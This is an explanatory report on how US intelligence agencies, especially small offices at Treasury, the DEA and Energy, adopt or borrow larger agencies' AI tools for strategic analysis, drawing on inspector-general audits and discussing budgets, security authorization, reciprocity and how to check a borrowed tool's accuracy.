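# Intelligence agencies and AI for strategic analysis: reliance on outside tools, and its oversight

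## Strategic analysis and the AI tools now used for it

Strategic analysis assesses large, long-run questions for senior policymakers, such as what another state intends or how a war is likely to go. Operational support instead meets a commander's immediate needs, such as finding where a particular ship or person is today. Intelligence agencies now give their strategic analysts AI systems, chiefly large language models like those behind commercial chatbots. The largest agencies can build or buy their own. Small intelligence offices often cannot, so they use, or expect to use, a larger agency's system, which is usually built on a model from one of a few companies. It is therefore unclear what a small office can check about a tool it neither built nor bought, how far its analysts should trust the output, and who is responsible for an assessment that turns out badly. The best public evidence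 is American, and it is thin in places because much of the work is secret.

In *AI and expertise*, an article on the website of the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, a counterintelligence analyst with the pen name Martin writes that policymakers delegate their senses and their sense-making to an intelligence service. They do so because they cannot sit in on another government's deliberations or look at its missiles themselves. Strategic analysis is almost entirely sense-making, so an analyst who hands part of it to an AI tool is delegating it a second time.

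### Why strategic judgements are hard to score

An analyst might be asked whether China's leadership will try to seize Taiwan by force within the next five years, and answer that this is unlikely, with a 20 percent chance. It is hard to tell whether that was a good answer, even after the five years have passed.

Wars of that size are rare, so there are almost no similar cases to check the estimate against. A weather forecaster who gives a 20 percent chance of rain learns the next day whether it rained, and can check hundreds more forecasts within the year. Suppose an intelligence office issued twenty unrelated warnings of war, each at 20 percent, when the true chance each time was only 10 percent. The office would expect about four wars, when it should expect about two. Four or more would still break out about 13 percent of the time by luck alone. Issuing twenty such warnings might take the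 office a decade or more, and the record could still fail to show that its estimates were twice the true risk.

The answers also come late, or never. An answer that takes five years may arrive after the analyst has moved to another subject, and people outside a leader's circle may never learn what he privately intended. Policymakers also act on what they read. If a warning leads Washington to send ships and no attack comes, outsiders can't tell whether the warning was wrong or the ships prevented the attack.

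All this limits what anyone can learn by testing an AI tool. A tester can score a machine translation against a linguist's version in an afternoon, but has no correct answer to score the judgement about Taiwan against. A tool can therefore have an excellent test record on tasks that have right answers, even though nobody has been able to test it on the judgements policymakers care about most.

### Eighteen elements and two budget figures

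The US intelligence community consists of 18 agencies and offices, which US law calls elements. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Spending Trends* (2024) places them in six departments and two independent agencies. Nine belong to the Defense Department, now also called the Department of War. Four of these are large agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, and the others are the intelligence branches of five armed services. The nine elements outside the department include the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the rest of the community.

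Four of the smaller intelligence elements matter most to the question of reliance on outside AI tools, and each belongs to a department or agency whose main work is not intelligence. The Treasury's Office of Intelligence and Analysis follows foreign money, including terrorist finance and sanctions evasion. The Energy Department's Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence draws on the nuclear expertise of the national laboratories. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research writes for diplomats. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) has an Office of National Security Intelligence, which works on issues that involve both the drug trade and national security.

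Their budgets are mostly secret, but the government publishes two totals. The National Intelligence Program pays for strategic work across all 18 elements, and the Military Intelligence Program pays for tactical and operational intelligence inside the Defense Department. Congress appropriated $78.1 billion for the national program in fiscal year 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*. The military figure for the same year, which the department disclosed on 30 October 2026, was $30.9 billion, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026), bringing the total to $109 billion. The requests for fiscal 2025 were $73.4 billion for the national program and $28.2 billion for the military one. For fiscal 2027, the government has requested $81.9 billion for the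 national program, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026), and $50 billion for the military program, about 62 percent more than the 2026 appropriation.

The public record contains little budget detail below those totals. The law requires disclosure of the national total only. George Tenet, then head of the CIA, argued in 1999 that even year-to-year changes in the budget would show foreign governments where Congress thought American intelligence was weak. Members of Congress introduced bills between 2014 and 2019 to publish a figure for each element, but they did not succeed. *Senate Report 119-51*, on the intelligence bill for fiscal 2026, repeats that secrecy rules out further detail "other than for limited unclassified appropriations". The Congressional Research Service notes that many departments also pay for some intelligence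 work out of their own funds, outside both programs. An outsider can therefore be sure that the Treasury's office is far smaller than the CIA, but usually cannot work out the ratio of their budgets, let alone what either spends on AI.

### How a language model answers a question

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developer splits an enormous amount of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and runs them through the program in sections. At each point, the program assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights (often many billions of them), to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Further training on examples and ratings of good answers turns this text predictor into a system that follows instructions.

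When an analyst types a question, the model's weights stay fixed. The model computes probabilities for the next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The word "rates" gets nearly all the probability after "the central bank raised interest", but many continuations are plausible after "the defence minister privately opposes". The model will produce one of them in the same fluent prose whether or not anything in its training supported it. Newer models first generate a long stretch of working, also one token at a time, and this helps a good deal on hard problems.

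A model on its own has an obvious gap for intelligence work. Its training stopped on some past date, and the company that trained it had no access to an agency's secret reporting, so last night's cables have left no trace in the weights. Retrieval from a document store fills the gap. In a typical system it works like this:

1. Software cuts the agency's reports into passages and converts each passage into a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
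2. When the analyst asks a question, the software converts the question in the same way and finds the passages whose numbers lie closest to it. Many systems run an ordinary keyword search alongside.
3. The software adds those passages to the model's input, together with the question and an instruction to answer from them and cite them.
4. The model generates its answer token by token, as before, with the passages now part of the text it continues.

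The analyst gets recent material and references to follow up, but the answer now depends on both a search and a model, and either can fail on its own. The model may misstate the passages the search finds, though an analyst who checks the citations has a fair chance of catching this. The search may also miss the one report that contradicts the rest. The answer can then mislead even if it is faithful to every passage in the input, and an analyst checking the citations has almost no chance of noticing the missing report.

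### What analysts use the tools for

*The Analytic Edge* (2020) goes through the analyst's working day and lists where AI might help. It was written by a task force at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, before today's language models existed, so most of the list describes what AI could do. It is still a good outline of the analyst's job.

The first task is triage, because more intercepts, cables and agents' reports arrive than anyone can read. An AI system can rank them, flag unusual ones and recommend others based on what the analyst has read before. Its errors are hard to notice because analysts don't open the reports ranked lowest. A system that learns from reading habits may also recommend more reports that agree with what the analyst already thinks.

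AI tools then translate and summarize what is left. Analysts can check the results against the originals, although an analyst with time to read every original would not need the summaries. CSIS also wanted software to write the daily updates on conflict zones, arguing that many of them only summarized press reports.

Language models have changed the prospects for drafting more than for any other part of strategic analysis. According to DiMolfetta, in *CIA plans for ‘AI coworkers’, deputy director says*, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that the agency's planned assistants would help draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. In the same sentence he promised that the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts". Key judgements are the short conclusions at the head of an assessment, and a busy reader may read nothing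 else. The promise is hard to reconcile with software helping to draft them, because choosing between "unlikely" and "very unlikely" is a large part of the thinking.

The remaining uses come after an analyst has formed a view. A system can search for reports that contradict a draft conclusion, or propose other explanations of the same evidence. CSIS had in mind analysts who trust a small set of closely held sources and discount the rest. This use looks especially promising for strategic work, because a suggested hypothesis can be useful even if it is wrong, and the analyst can easily discard a bad one. CSIS also thought that corroboration from a machine could strengthen a conclusion. This is less convincing, because a matching answer from the model adds very little if it rests on the same reports the analyst used.

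The CSIS brief concluded that AI could not replicate all the complexities of strategic analysis, but that conclusion is too old to count as evidence about current models. One obstacle behind it was that cleared staff had to label large amounts of data by hand. That obstacle has shrunk, because a modern language model can summarize a report without anyone having labelled thousands of similar ones first. Another is the difficulty of moving tools developed on open material onto classified networks, which better models do not remove because it comes from security rules. Reaching a new conclusion would require a way to score strategic judgements, and the Taiwan question shows how hard that is.

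### How far the CIA has got

Much of the public detail on adoption concerns the CIA. Ellis described its plans on 9 April 2026 at an event held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy group. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that the agency would put AI "coworkers" into its analytic software for basic tasks, and that employees would eventually run teams of AI agents. An agent is a language model that software allows to plan steps, run searches or other programs, and continue from the results. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which relays reporting by Politico, reports that the agency had tested 300 AI projects over the past year, in areas including data processing and translation. It also reports that the assistants would reach all the analysis platforms over the next few years, while Semafor's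 *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that Ellis said within two years. Ellis also announced that the agency had produced a report by machine.

The 300 projects were tested, but not necessarily adopted for daily use. The press accounts do not give the number that passed, the criteria for passing, or the number that involved strategic analysis rather than tasks such as translating intercepts.

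Since April the news has been mostly about organization. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) describes a presidential memorandum of June 2026 that told the intelligence community to buy AI faster and work more with commercial firms. The CIA has renamed and narrowed its digital directorate and opened an Office of Corporate Partnerships, which has already dealt with Amazon, Google, Dell and SpaceX. The NSA planned a new AI centre and a wider reorganization that would begin in October 2026 and be fully working in January 2027. John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, defended the pace: "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). Some of the pressure comes from former insiders such as Schlickenmaier, once a senior CIA analyst, who writes in *Software-Defined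 Intelligence* that without radical change the intelligence community risks becoming obsolete before it notices. As of December 2026, Ellis's figures from April appear to be the latest available to the public.

### Dependence on an agency and dependence on a company

An AI system is an outside tool if the office using it neither built nor bought it, or if it runs on a model that a company owns. An office can have either kind of dependence, or both.

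Suppose the Treasury's intelligence office (the receiving office) uses an assistant that the CIA (the providing agency) runs. The CIA decides who gets an account, which documents the search covers, what tests to run and whether to share the results. Suppose also that the assistant uses a model the CIA licenses from a company. The company chose the training data, decides when to retire a version, and may write limits on use into the contract. The CIA depends only on the company, while the Treasury's office depends on both and is not a party to their contract.

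Ellis said in April that the CIA would not let private companies dictate how it uses their technology. The Decoder took the remark as aimed at Anthropic, an AI company then in dispute with the Pentagon over contractual limits on its models. An agency with the CIA's budget can take that position and look for another supplier, but a receiving office has no supplier of its own to bargain with.

Agencies that share a system also share its faults. In November 2026 the press reported a breach of an unclassified system for analysing open sources. WPXI's *Hackers breach CIA’s unclassified computer system* (2026) names three affected agencies: the CIA, ODNI and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery. All three are large or central bodies with their own security staff. For the small offices, the best public evidence comes from audits published in 2024 and 2025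 by inspectors general, the independent auditors inside departments and agencies.

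## Why small intelligence offices use larger agencies' AI

Government offices routinely share services. A small intelligence office may use another agency's payroll system or secure network. This rarely affects the quality of its analysis, and staff can check for themselves whether they have been paid.

When an AI tool does part of the analysis, its users may not notice what it has left out. A receiving office depends on its provider, rather than just sharing a service with it, when it could not pay for a replacement from its own budget and has too little expertise to judge how well the tool works. Dependence is a matter of degree. An office that borrows translation software hardly depends on it if the office's own linguists check the output and could do the work without it. Dependence is heavy when an office has no technical staff and no money for an alternative.

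### The audits Congress ordered

Most of the public evidence on which small offices use larger agencies' AI exists because of the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023, which Congress passed in December 2022. The act directed the intelligence elements to adopt AI faster. It also required their inspectors general to report within two years on what each element had done to build, buy and use AI, how far it had carried out the act, and which administrative or technical barriers were slowing it down.

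The inspectors general coordinated their work. The Treasury's auditors attended monthly meetings with their counterparts from other elements, and the Energy Department's auditors followed audit steps supplied by the DNI's inspector general. Their reports cover largely the same topics, so comparing them is reasonable.

The audits are also limited because none of them measured whether borrowed tools improved an office's assessments. The act's premise was that faster adoption was desirable, and the auditors looked for obstacles to it, mainly through interviews, questionnaires and documents.

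### An office with no AI

The Treasury's Office of Intelligence and Analysis (OIA) writes strategic intelligence for policymakers and can draw on the department's financial data. According to *OIA Does Not Have Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), a report by the department's Office of Inspector General, OIA had not developed, acquired or adopted any AI. It had given its chief data officer the title of chief AI officer.

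The inspector general's report, published on 2 April 2025, covers June 2023 to April 2024 and draws on fieldwork done between July and September 2024. The auditors interviewed and sent questionnaires to the office's officials and its support and technology staff, spoke to the department's procurement staff, and checked some of the answers with the DNI's inspector general. They acknowledge relying primarily on testimony. That testimony is good evidence that the office had no AI programme, since its technology managers would have known about one. It is weaker evidence about individual analysts' use of AI, because analysts do not appear among the people interviewed and might have had accounts on another agency's system.

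The office had tried to get money. It asked the department for funds to explore AI in fiscal 2025, and the Treasury left the item out of its budget request, so Congress never had the chance to approve or refuse it. Officials also told the auditors about three other barriers:

- The office had no internal AI policy, because its chief AI officer was waiting for guidance that the DNI had not issued.
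- It lacked people who could evaluate AI code or write and manage agreements with AI suppliers.
- Its computer systems could not support AI. The office first had to finish moving them to a secure cloud service, which it expected to do between January and March 2025, and then reconfigure its existing applications.

Treasury OIG concluded that such a small office would probably not be among the first to adopt AI and "may rely on AI-related efforts of the broader IC and its larger elements" (IC stands for intelligence community). The auditors based this expectation on the office's size and lack of funds. They did not report that the office was using a larger agency's AI or had an agreement to do so.

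### One borrowed tool and 800 products a month

The DEA's Office of National Security Intelligence is the smallest of the 18 U.S. intelligence elements and has less than one percent of the DEA's workforce. The Department of Justice OIG's *Audit of the DEA’s and FBI’s Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (December 2024) found that the office used one AI tool, which an intelligence element outside both the DEA and the Justice Department had built and vetted. The tool sorts and summarizes foreign open-source reporting on drug-related topics that interest the DEA's leaders. The public report does not name the element that built the tool or describe the vetting.

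The audit covered roughly December 2022 to September 2024. The auditors interviewed the office's staff and the DEA's chief data officer, and read policies and the office's answers to ODNI's questions about AI. The office told them it had no plans to develop or acquire its own AI. It said it would use tools from other intelligence agencies or the wider DEA, and would keep attending intelligence community forums to learn which tools others had vetted and were using.

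Meanwhile the staff did their main job by hand. Each month they reviewed thousands of reports from DEA investigations and turned them into about 800 intelligence products for other agencies, or nearly 40 every working day. Officials said they had earlier tried to get tools to automate this work. Those attempts failed; the DEA had preferred to spend its limited money on systems for the whole agency.

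The borrowed tool therefore helped with foreign press reports, which many agencies read, but not with the DEA's own investigative files, which make the office useful to the rest of the intelligence community. This may be a general weakness of borrowed tools, since the agency providing them has more reason to build for tasks that many offices share than for material that only one small office holds. One case can't establish the pattern, but the Treasury could have the same problem with its financial data.

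The case also provides limited evidence about strategic analysis, because picking out what matters from investigative reports is quite different from judging what another government intends. The tool sorts and summarizes material, which analysts do well before they draft a judgement.

### Borrowed AI on old computers

The Energy Department's Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence relied more heavily on other agencies' AI, at least by the auditors' description. Department of Energy OIG's *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy’s Integration* (9 December 2024) reports that the office was using AI from other agencies and planned to introduce several AI technologies of its own. The report does not give the number of borrowed tools, name the agencies that supplied them or describe how analysts used them. From February to October 2024, the auditors spoke with the office's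 federal staff and reviewed documents.

The office had an informal data science working group by 2019, hired an official to oversee AI before the law required one, and wrote intelligence about the state of AI in other countries. But its computer systems were outdated, and its plan for replacing them did not take AI into account. Its chief information officer told the auditors that he or she had no experience implementing AI and had concentrated on securing the network. The office had no AI policy and intended to apply to AI the controls it used for ordinary software, such as tracking changes to a system's configuration.

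Ordinary controls weren't designed to check a language model's accuracy. Configuration management, for example, is useful for confirming that nobody has altered a program, but it can't show whether a model summarizes a report on a foreign reactor correctly. The auditors recommended AI training for the chief information officer and other officials, and the office had recently hired a company to provide some.

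The Department of Energy OIG's audit excluded the AI that the department's national laboratories build for other intelligence agencies, which pay the full cost. The department may therefore have been supplying AI to larger agencies while its own intelligence office borrowed AI from other agencies. An intelligence office evidently doesn't get a budget to employ expert engineers just because its department has them elsewhere.

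### How the offices compare

Homeland Security's inspector general audited the same subject. The legal database vLex, in its listing *Department of Homeland Security, Office of Inspector General Reports*, gives the audit's title as *DHS Initiated Efforts to Use Artificial Intelligence to Improve Intelligence Collection and Analysis*. The title suggests that work had begun, which would put the department ahead of the Treasury's office. A separate audit examined AI governance across the whole department. In that audit, the inspector general praised the department's recent steps but identified 20 areas for improvement, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025).

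The table compares these audits. Its first three rows use findings from the Treasury, Department of Justice and Department of Energy OIGs.

| Intelligence office | AI tools in 2024 | Source of the tools | Money | Staff | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | None | None | Fiscal 2025 bid did not reach the department's budget request | Lacked AI training and expertise | Too little capacity; move to secure cloud unfinished |
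| DEA | One | Another intelligence element | Earlier bids for automation failed | Had the skills to use AI tools, by its own account; had not explored outside hiring | DEA officials cited problems with data architecture and IT |
| Energy | Some, number not published | Other agencies; several tools of its own planned | Fiscal 2025 budget lacked the resources to fully implement AI | Chief information officer had no AI experience; AI officer said the programme needed expert staff | Outdated; replacement plan did not account for AI |
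| Homeland Security | Efforts begun, judging by the audit's title | Not obtained | Not obtained | Not obtained | Not obtained |

The entries on staff seem contradictory because they refer to different kinds of work. The DEA's office said that its staff had the skills to use AI tools effectively, which is plausible for a tool that summarizes press reports. The Treasury's office meant people who could examine a system's code and negotiate with its supplier. Borrowing a tool removes much of the need for this second group, which is a large part of its appeal, but the borrowing office may then never employ anyone who can tell whether the tool is any good.

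The three offices are a small sample and don't include the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research, which a different inspector general oversees. Public findings on larger bodies are also limited. Intelligence Community OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) summarizes a parallel audit of ODNI, completed in December 2024. The auditors found that parts of ODNI were developing, acquiring, adopting or maintaining AI, and that there were some barriers to faster progress. They made no recommendations because ODNI was still making progress on the law's requirements. More detail is in a classified annex. The Defense Intelligence Agency's inspector general announced an audit of that agency with similar aims.

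### Why the other remedies wait for money

Officials at the Treasury's office named lack of funding as the main barrier. The chief AI officer told the auditors that it kept the office from dealing with the other barriers and from discovering problems it had not yet reached. For example, an office that has never tried to connect a model to its files doesn't know what problems that will cause.

Small intelligence offices use larger agencies' AI largely because much of the cost of an AI system does not depend on the number of users. Suppose, using invented figures, that a secure assistant costs $3 million a year for servers, engineers and security approval, plus $500 for each user. An agency with 3,000 analysts would pay $1,500 per analyst, while an office with 60 analysts would pay $50,500 per analyst for its own system. If the office joined the larger agency's system instead, the extra cost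 would be only $30,000 a year in total.

The other remedies all depend on funding. An office needs salaries for people who can evaluate AI products and write the agreements, and modern computer systems cost money even before they run any AI. Faster purchasing rules are of little use to an office with nothing to spend. In February 2024, the DNI gave the heads of all the intelligence elements "other transaction authority", which lets them make research and prototype agreements outside the normal procurement rules. The Department of Energy OIG puts the limit at $75 million per agreement. The Treasury's office received this authority while it was unable to get money even to explore AI.

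An office that fails to get money for AI in one budget cycle waits at least a year for another chance. Energy officials told the auditors that the fiscal 2025 budget was finished without enough money to implement AI fully, so they could not get the money before fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. A small intelligence office must also first win the support of its own department, whose main work is not intelligence. From its own point of view, the DEA probably made a sensible choice when it favored agency-wide systems over a tool for less than one percent of its staff.

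A lack of money doesn't fully explain the unfinished work. That explanation comes from the officials themselves, who may prefer to blame the budget rather than their own planning, and some of the work would have cost little. The head of the Treasury's office only had to formally delegate the new purchasing power to one of its officials, but had not done so as of December 2024. Officials there considered the purchasing problem solved once the DNI had acted. Treasury OIG disagreed because the department had not yet drafted its own regulations for using the power.

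Poor planning can also cause a lack of funding. Energy officials had identified some of the posts and technologies they wanted, but had not set them out in a formal analysis of what the office lacked. A department has little reason to fund needs that nobody has documented. Without funding, the office cannot easily hire someone to document them, so its budget request may be no stronger the next year.

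### The case for sharing and the auditors' reply

Sharing AI tools saves taxpayers money, because if each of the 18 elements of the U.S. intelligence community bought its own assistant for summarizing the foreign press, they would pay for nearly the same thing 18 times. A large agency can also afford specialists to test the product before anyone uses it, and an office like the DEA's benefits from their work. The Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General (OIG) acknowledged that a smaller office gains from relying on others in this way.

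The FBI's experience, which the auditors examined in the same report, shows how much work an office avoids by borrowing another agency's AI. The FBI is far larger than the DEA's intelligence office, and all of it belongs to the intelligence community. An FBI council reviewed proposed uses of AI for compliance with ethical principles. Between January 2022 and July 2024 the council approved 20 uses, taking an average of 40 days each. In 2024 it paused all but urgent reviews because new federal rules were arriving. By that July another 17 proposals had been waiting for an average of 173 days, and one of them for 302.

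Even the FBI lacked a research and development budget, which an FBI official said other intelligence agencies had. Its staff said this made it hard to justify spending limited funds on unproven technology when current operations needed the money. The FBI also had trouble learning what was inside its vendors' products. If an organization the size of the FBI struggles to test, buy and approve AI, the smallest element in the intelligence community can hardly expect to do so alone.

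The Department of Justice OIG objected that the DEA's office had never worked out what it needed, but did not tell it to stop borrowing other agencies' tools. The office could learn through the forums which tools other agencies already had, but not necessarily that its own review of thousands of investigative reports was a good candidate for automation. The auditors thought the office risked missing chances to improve its work and free its analysts for other duties. They recommended that the DEA assess the office's needs and identify specific ways for it to use AI.

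A small office that waits for others to find the problems with AI is arguably being prudent. The auditors noted that this office had no backlog, and they did not estimate how many hours AI would save. An error in an automated product would also reach the national security partners who receive the office's work.

That is a fair reason to delay buying a tool, but not to skip assessing what the office needs. Listing the tasks that take the most time and the errors that would do the most harm costs very little compared with a new system. An office that borrows tools also needs this assessment to judge whether to accept what the provider offers. It can then refuse a tool that doesn't suit its material, or ask for a particular feature. The recommendation would have been worth following even if the DEA's office never bought its own tool.

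### What may have changed since 2024

The audits describe these offices as they were in 2024 at the latest, and AI products have changed a great deal since then. The audits cannot show which tools the offices use at the end of 2026, or whether their analysts now have accounts on larger agencies' AI assistants. The June 2026 presidential memorandum on buying AI faster may also have changed small offices' position.

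By the time the auditors finished, the Energy Department's managers had accepted all the recommendations, said they were preparing AI funding requests for fiscal 2026, and promised regular training for the whole intelligence office. The Treasury's move to the cloud, if it finished on time, would have removed one obstacle by spring 2025. The DEA as a whole was testing a generative AI tool built on large language models, so its intelligence office might end up borrowing from its own parent agency, which would at least have access to the investigative files.

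On 31 March 2025, more than three months after the audit, the Department of Justice OIG still listed the needs assessment recommended to the DEA as open. It is harder to tell whether the Energy Department's office got the AI funds it planned to request for fiscal 2026, because the published budget totals do not show what each office receives.

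## What a receiving office can verify about a tool others built and tested

The DEA's intelligence office got its one AI tool from another agency, which had built and vetted it. Vetting could mean that engineers looked for security holes, that analysts compared the tool's summaries with the original reports, or both. An office that borrows a tool needs to know which checks were done, because the first tests security and the second tests accuracy.

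Assurance is evidence that a system works well and safely enough for a stated use, so evidence for one use may be weak evidence for another. Suppose the providing agency tested a summarizing tool on foreign press reports and it did well. If the DEA's office then used it on investigative files, the tool would have to process informants' nicknames and agents' shorthand that the testers may never have tried. The earlier result would still have some value, since a tool that fails on press reports will probably fail on investigative files too, but success on press reports is much weaker evidence that the tool will work on investigative files.

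### Four kinds of assurance

An office can have evidence about a tool's security, accuracy on a test set, fitness for a particular analytic use, and performance after deployment.

Security approval is called an authorization to operate. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management*, a directive in force since October 2024, defines this as a management decision that explicitly accepts a defined level of risk from running a system in a specific environment. A senior official, normally the element's chief information officer, decides after a separate assessor has examined the system's security and privacy controls. The directive grades the harm that could follow from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, which roughly means that secrets leak, someone tampers with the data, or the system goes down.

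A triage tool that never flagged a report would be useless, but it could pass that assessment because it would leak nothing and stay online. The official is also supposed to weigh operational performance, and under ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive signed that January, elements are to consult their chief AI officer during authorization when necessary. Somebody may therefore ask about accuracy, but the approval is not evidence that anybody did or that the answer was good.

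Testers usually measure a tool's accuracy by running it on a test set, a collection of inputs with known right answers, and counting the errors. A score of 94 percent indicates how accurate the tool will be on an office's own documents only to the extent that they resemble the test inputs.

Whether a tool is fit for an analytic use also depends on what analysts do with its output and which mistakes do the most harm. A summarizer that drops one detail in twenty may be fine for deciding which reports to read in full, but it is dangerous if an analyst writes an assessment from the summary and the missing detail was that the source had heard the story second-hand.

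Monitoring after deployment is necessary because a tool that suited an office last year may not suit it now. If drug traffickers switch from fentanyl to a new compound, a tool tuned to reports about fentanyl misses reports about its replacement. The providing agency may not notice. Suppose it has 3,000 analysts on the system, the receiving office has 60, everyone uses it equally, and accuracy is 90 percent for both groups. If accuracy on the small office's questions fell to 50 percent, accuracy across all users would fall only to about 89 percent.

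### One triage tool in two offices

A tool with the same error rates at two offices can be far less useful to one than to the other. An illustrative triage tool finds 90 percent of the relevant reports and wrongly flags 5 percent of the irrelevant ones. The providing agency and the receiving office each run 10,000 reports through it. At the providing agency, 20 percent of the reports are relevant, but at the receiving office, which is looking for something rarer, only 1 percent are.

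| | Providing agency | Receiving office |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant reports | 2,000 | 100 |
| Relevant reports flagged | 1,800 | 90 |
| Irrelevant reports | 8,000 | 9,900 |
| Irrelevant reports flagged | 400 | 495 |
| All flags | 2,200 | 585 |
| Share of flags that are right | 82% | 15% |

If a tool flags 90 percent of relevant reports and wrongly flags 5 percent of irrelevant ones, the share of its flags that are right is 0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of reports that are relevant. As *p* falls, a larger share of the flags are wrong. If 20 percent of the providing agency's reports are relevant, it could truthfully tell its partner that 82 percent of the tool's flags are right. But if only 100 of the receiving office's 10,000 reports are relevant, analysts there would find five or six wrong flags for every right one. To match the 82 percent, the tool would have to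 wrongly flag only about 20 of the 9,900 irrelevant reports, an error rate of 0.2 percent instead of 5.

The tool can still be useful to the smaller office. Its analysts would read 585 reports instead of 10,000 but miss ten relevant ones. The time saved is well worth that loss if they want background on a trend, but the loss could be disastrous if they are looking for the one report that warns of an attack.

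The receiving office should therefore ask the provider what share of relevant reports the tool finds and what share of irrelevant ones it flags. The office can then estimate how many of its own reports are relevant and do the rest of the arithmetic itself. The result will probably still be too optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the tool's error rates stay the same on unfamiliar material, and they often get worse.

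### AI that the buyer cannot see

An agency that provides a tool can pass on only what it knows, and it may know little about a commercial product. FBI staff told the Department of Justice OIG that vendors may embed AI in their products without the buyer knowing. The FBI can be certain only if it receives a software bill of materials, a list of the components inside a program, and such lists were still uncommon in 2024. FBI employees could therefore be unknowingly using AI that the FBI has not reviewed.

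A 2021 executive order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to write guidance under which vendors would supply these lists. NIST acknowledged in the guidance that federal buyers' ability to use them was at an early stage. Even a complete list could show only that a product contains a language model, not how often the model misreads a report.

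An FBI official said that vendors don't have to obtain independent tests of the models embedded in their products, so the FBI worked with NIST to test the accuracy of certain facial recognition products. Facial recognition is unusually well suited to outside testing because a laboratory can assemble thousands of pairs of photographs and know whether each pair shows the same person. There is no comparable collection of correct summaries for testing tools that summarize secret cables.

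In the intelligence law for fiscal 2023, Congress required documentation of the data used to train models and of capabilities that agencies buy from third parties, according to The Washington Times (2024). The law also requires the DNI to write policies on performance objectives for those products, including how agencies should enforce them by contract, according to the text reproduced in congress.wiki's *usc 50 3334m*. These provisions could help the agency that signs the contract a good deal. A receiving office has no contract with the supplier, so it must ask the providing agency what the supplier promised and rely on that agency to enforce it.

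### How one agency accepts another's approval

Intelligence agencies call the acceptance of each other's approvals reciprocity. ODNI's security directive starts from the premise that on connected networks a risk accepted by one element is in effect accepted by all of them. For a shared AI tool, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The providing agency's assessor examines the system. Its authorizing official approves the system in writing, with reasons and any conditions or limits.
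2. The agency shares the decision and the security and privacy assessment with the receiving office.
3. The receiving office accepts the assessment as far as practical without repeating the tests, unless its own authorizing official thinks more testing is necessary.
4. The office should still test any differences in configuration that come with its own environment.
5. If its official finds the risk unacceptable, the matter goes to the intelligence community's chief information officer, who mediates.

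The directive's recommendation to test configuration differences is sensible for security. A flaw in a program's encryption is the same in every office that runs the program in the same way, so a second test adds little. But a summarizer's accuracy also depends on the documents and the questions, which differ between offices even if every setting is identical. Testing configuration differences would not catch the resulting differences in accuracy.

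Under the directive, accepting an approval "does not confer data reciprocity", which appears to mean it gives no right to the other agency's data. An office could therefore receive a tool and its security papers without being able to see the documents the provider tested it on.

Under reciprocity, American elements must also accept the approvals that their Five Eyes partners (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) give their own systems to handle US intelligence at equivalent levels of classification. An American report could in principle pass through an allied AI tool that no American office has checked for accuracy.

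ODNI has recently made reciprocity easier. Its *DNI Gabbard Announces Largest-Ever Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Investment and Modernization Effort* (2026), issued on 26 March, announced a shared repository of cybersecurity authorizations for the whole intelligence community and new policies to promote reciprocity with the Defense Department's systems. CyberScoop's *ODNI tackles AI, threat hunting, app cybersecurity in year-one tech review* (2026) explains that the repository is meant to let agencies rely on tests of an app that others have already done. This should save a small office months of paperwork if it works as intended.

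A receiving office can probably use the repository to learn whether someone has approved a tool, and for what kind of network. The repository will help much less with accuracy, and there is no public evidence that it shows how often a tool is wrong. ODNI described the contents as cybersecurity authorizations and did not mention accuracy tests, model versions, known failures or records of use. A policy framework and standards to speed up AI adoption were still in development at the time, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026).

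### What else comes with a shared tool

Outside the security papers, the public record consists mostly of rules. It contains little about what providing agencies actually hand over.

Test results are the most useful thing a provider could share, but the rules on sharing them are vague. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2025) gave the intelligence community's chief information officer until 18 December 2026 to identify the AI systems that other elements could most easily reuse. For those systems, each element's chief AI officer must adopt a policy that promotes sharing code and "other key technical components", including models and their weights, but the law does not name test results. An office with engineers and servers could run its own tests on the weights, but most offices that borrow tools have neither. ODNI's AI directive requires each element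 to audit its AI periodically and to let "IC element personnel" review and verify the results. It is unclear whether that includes personnel from a different element.

A receiving office has a better chance of verifying a model's version. The same directive tells ODNI's chief AI officer for the community to designate a central registry, where each element must register every model it has. The entries must be open to the rest of the community, apart from some that secrecy rules exempt. The directive left what entries must contain to be decided later. If they record exact versions and dates, an office could see whether a tool has changed since the office tested it, which product names alone would do little to show.

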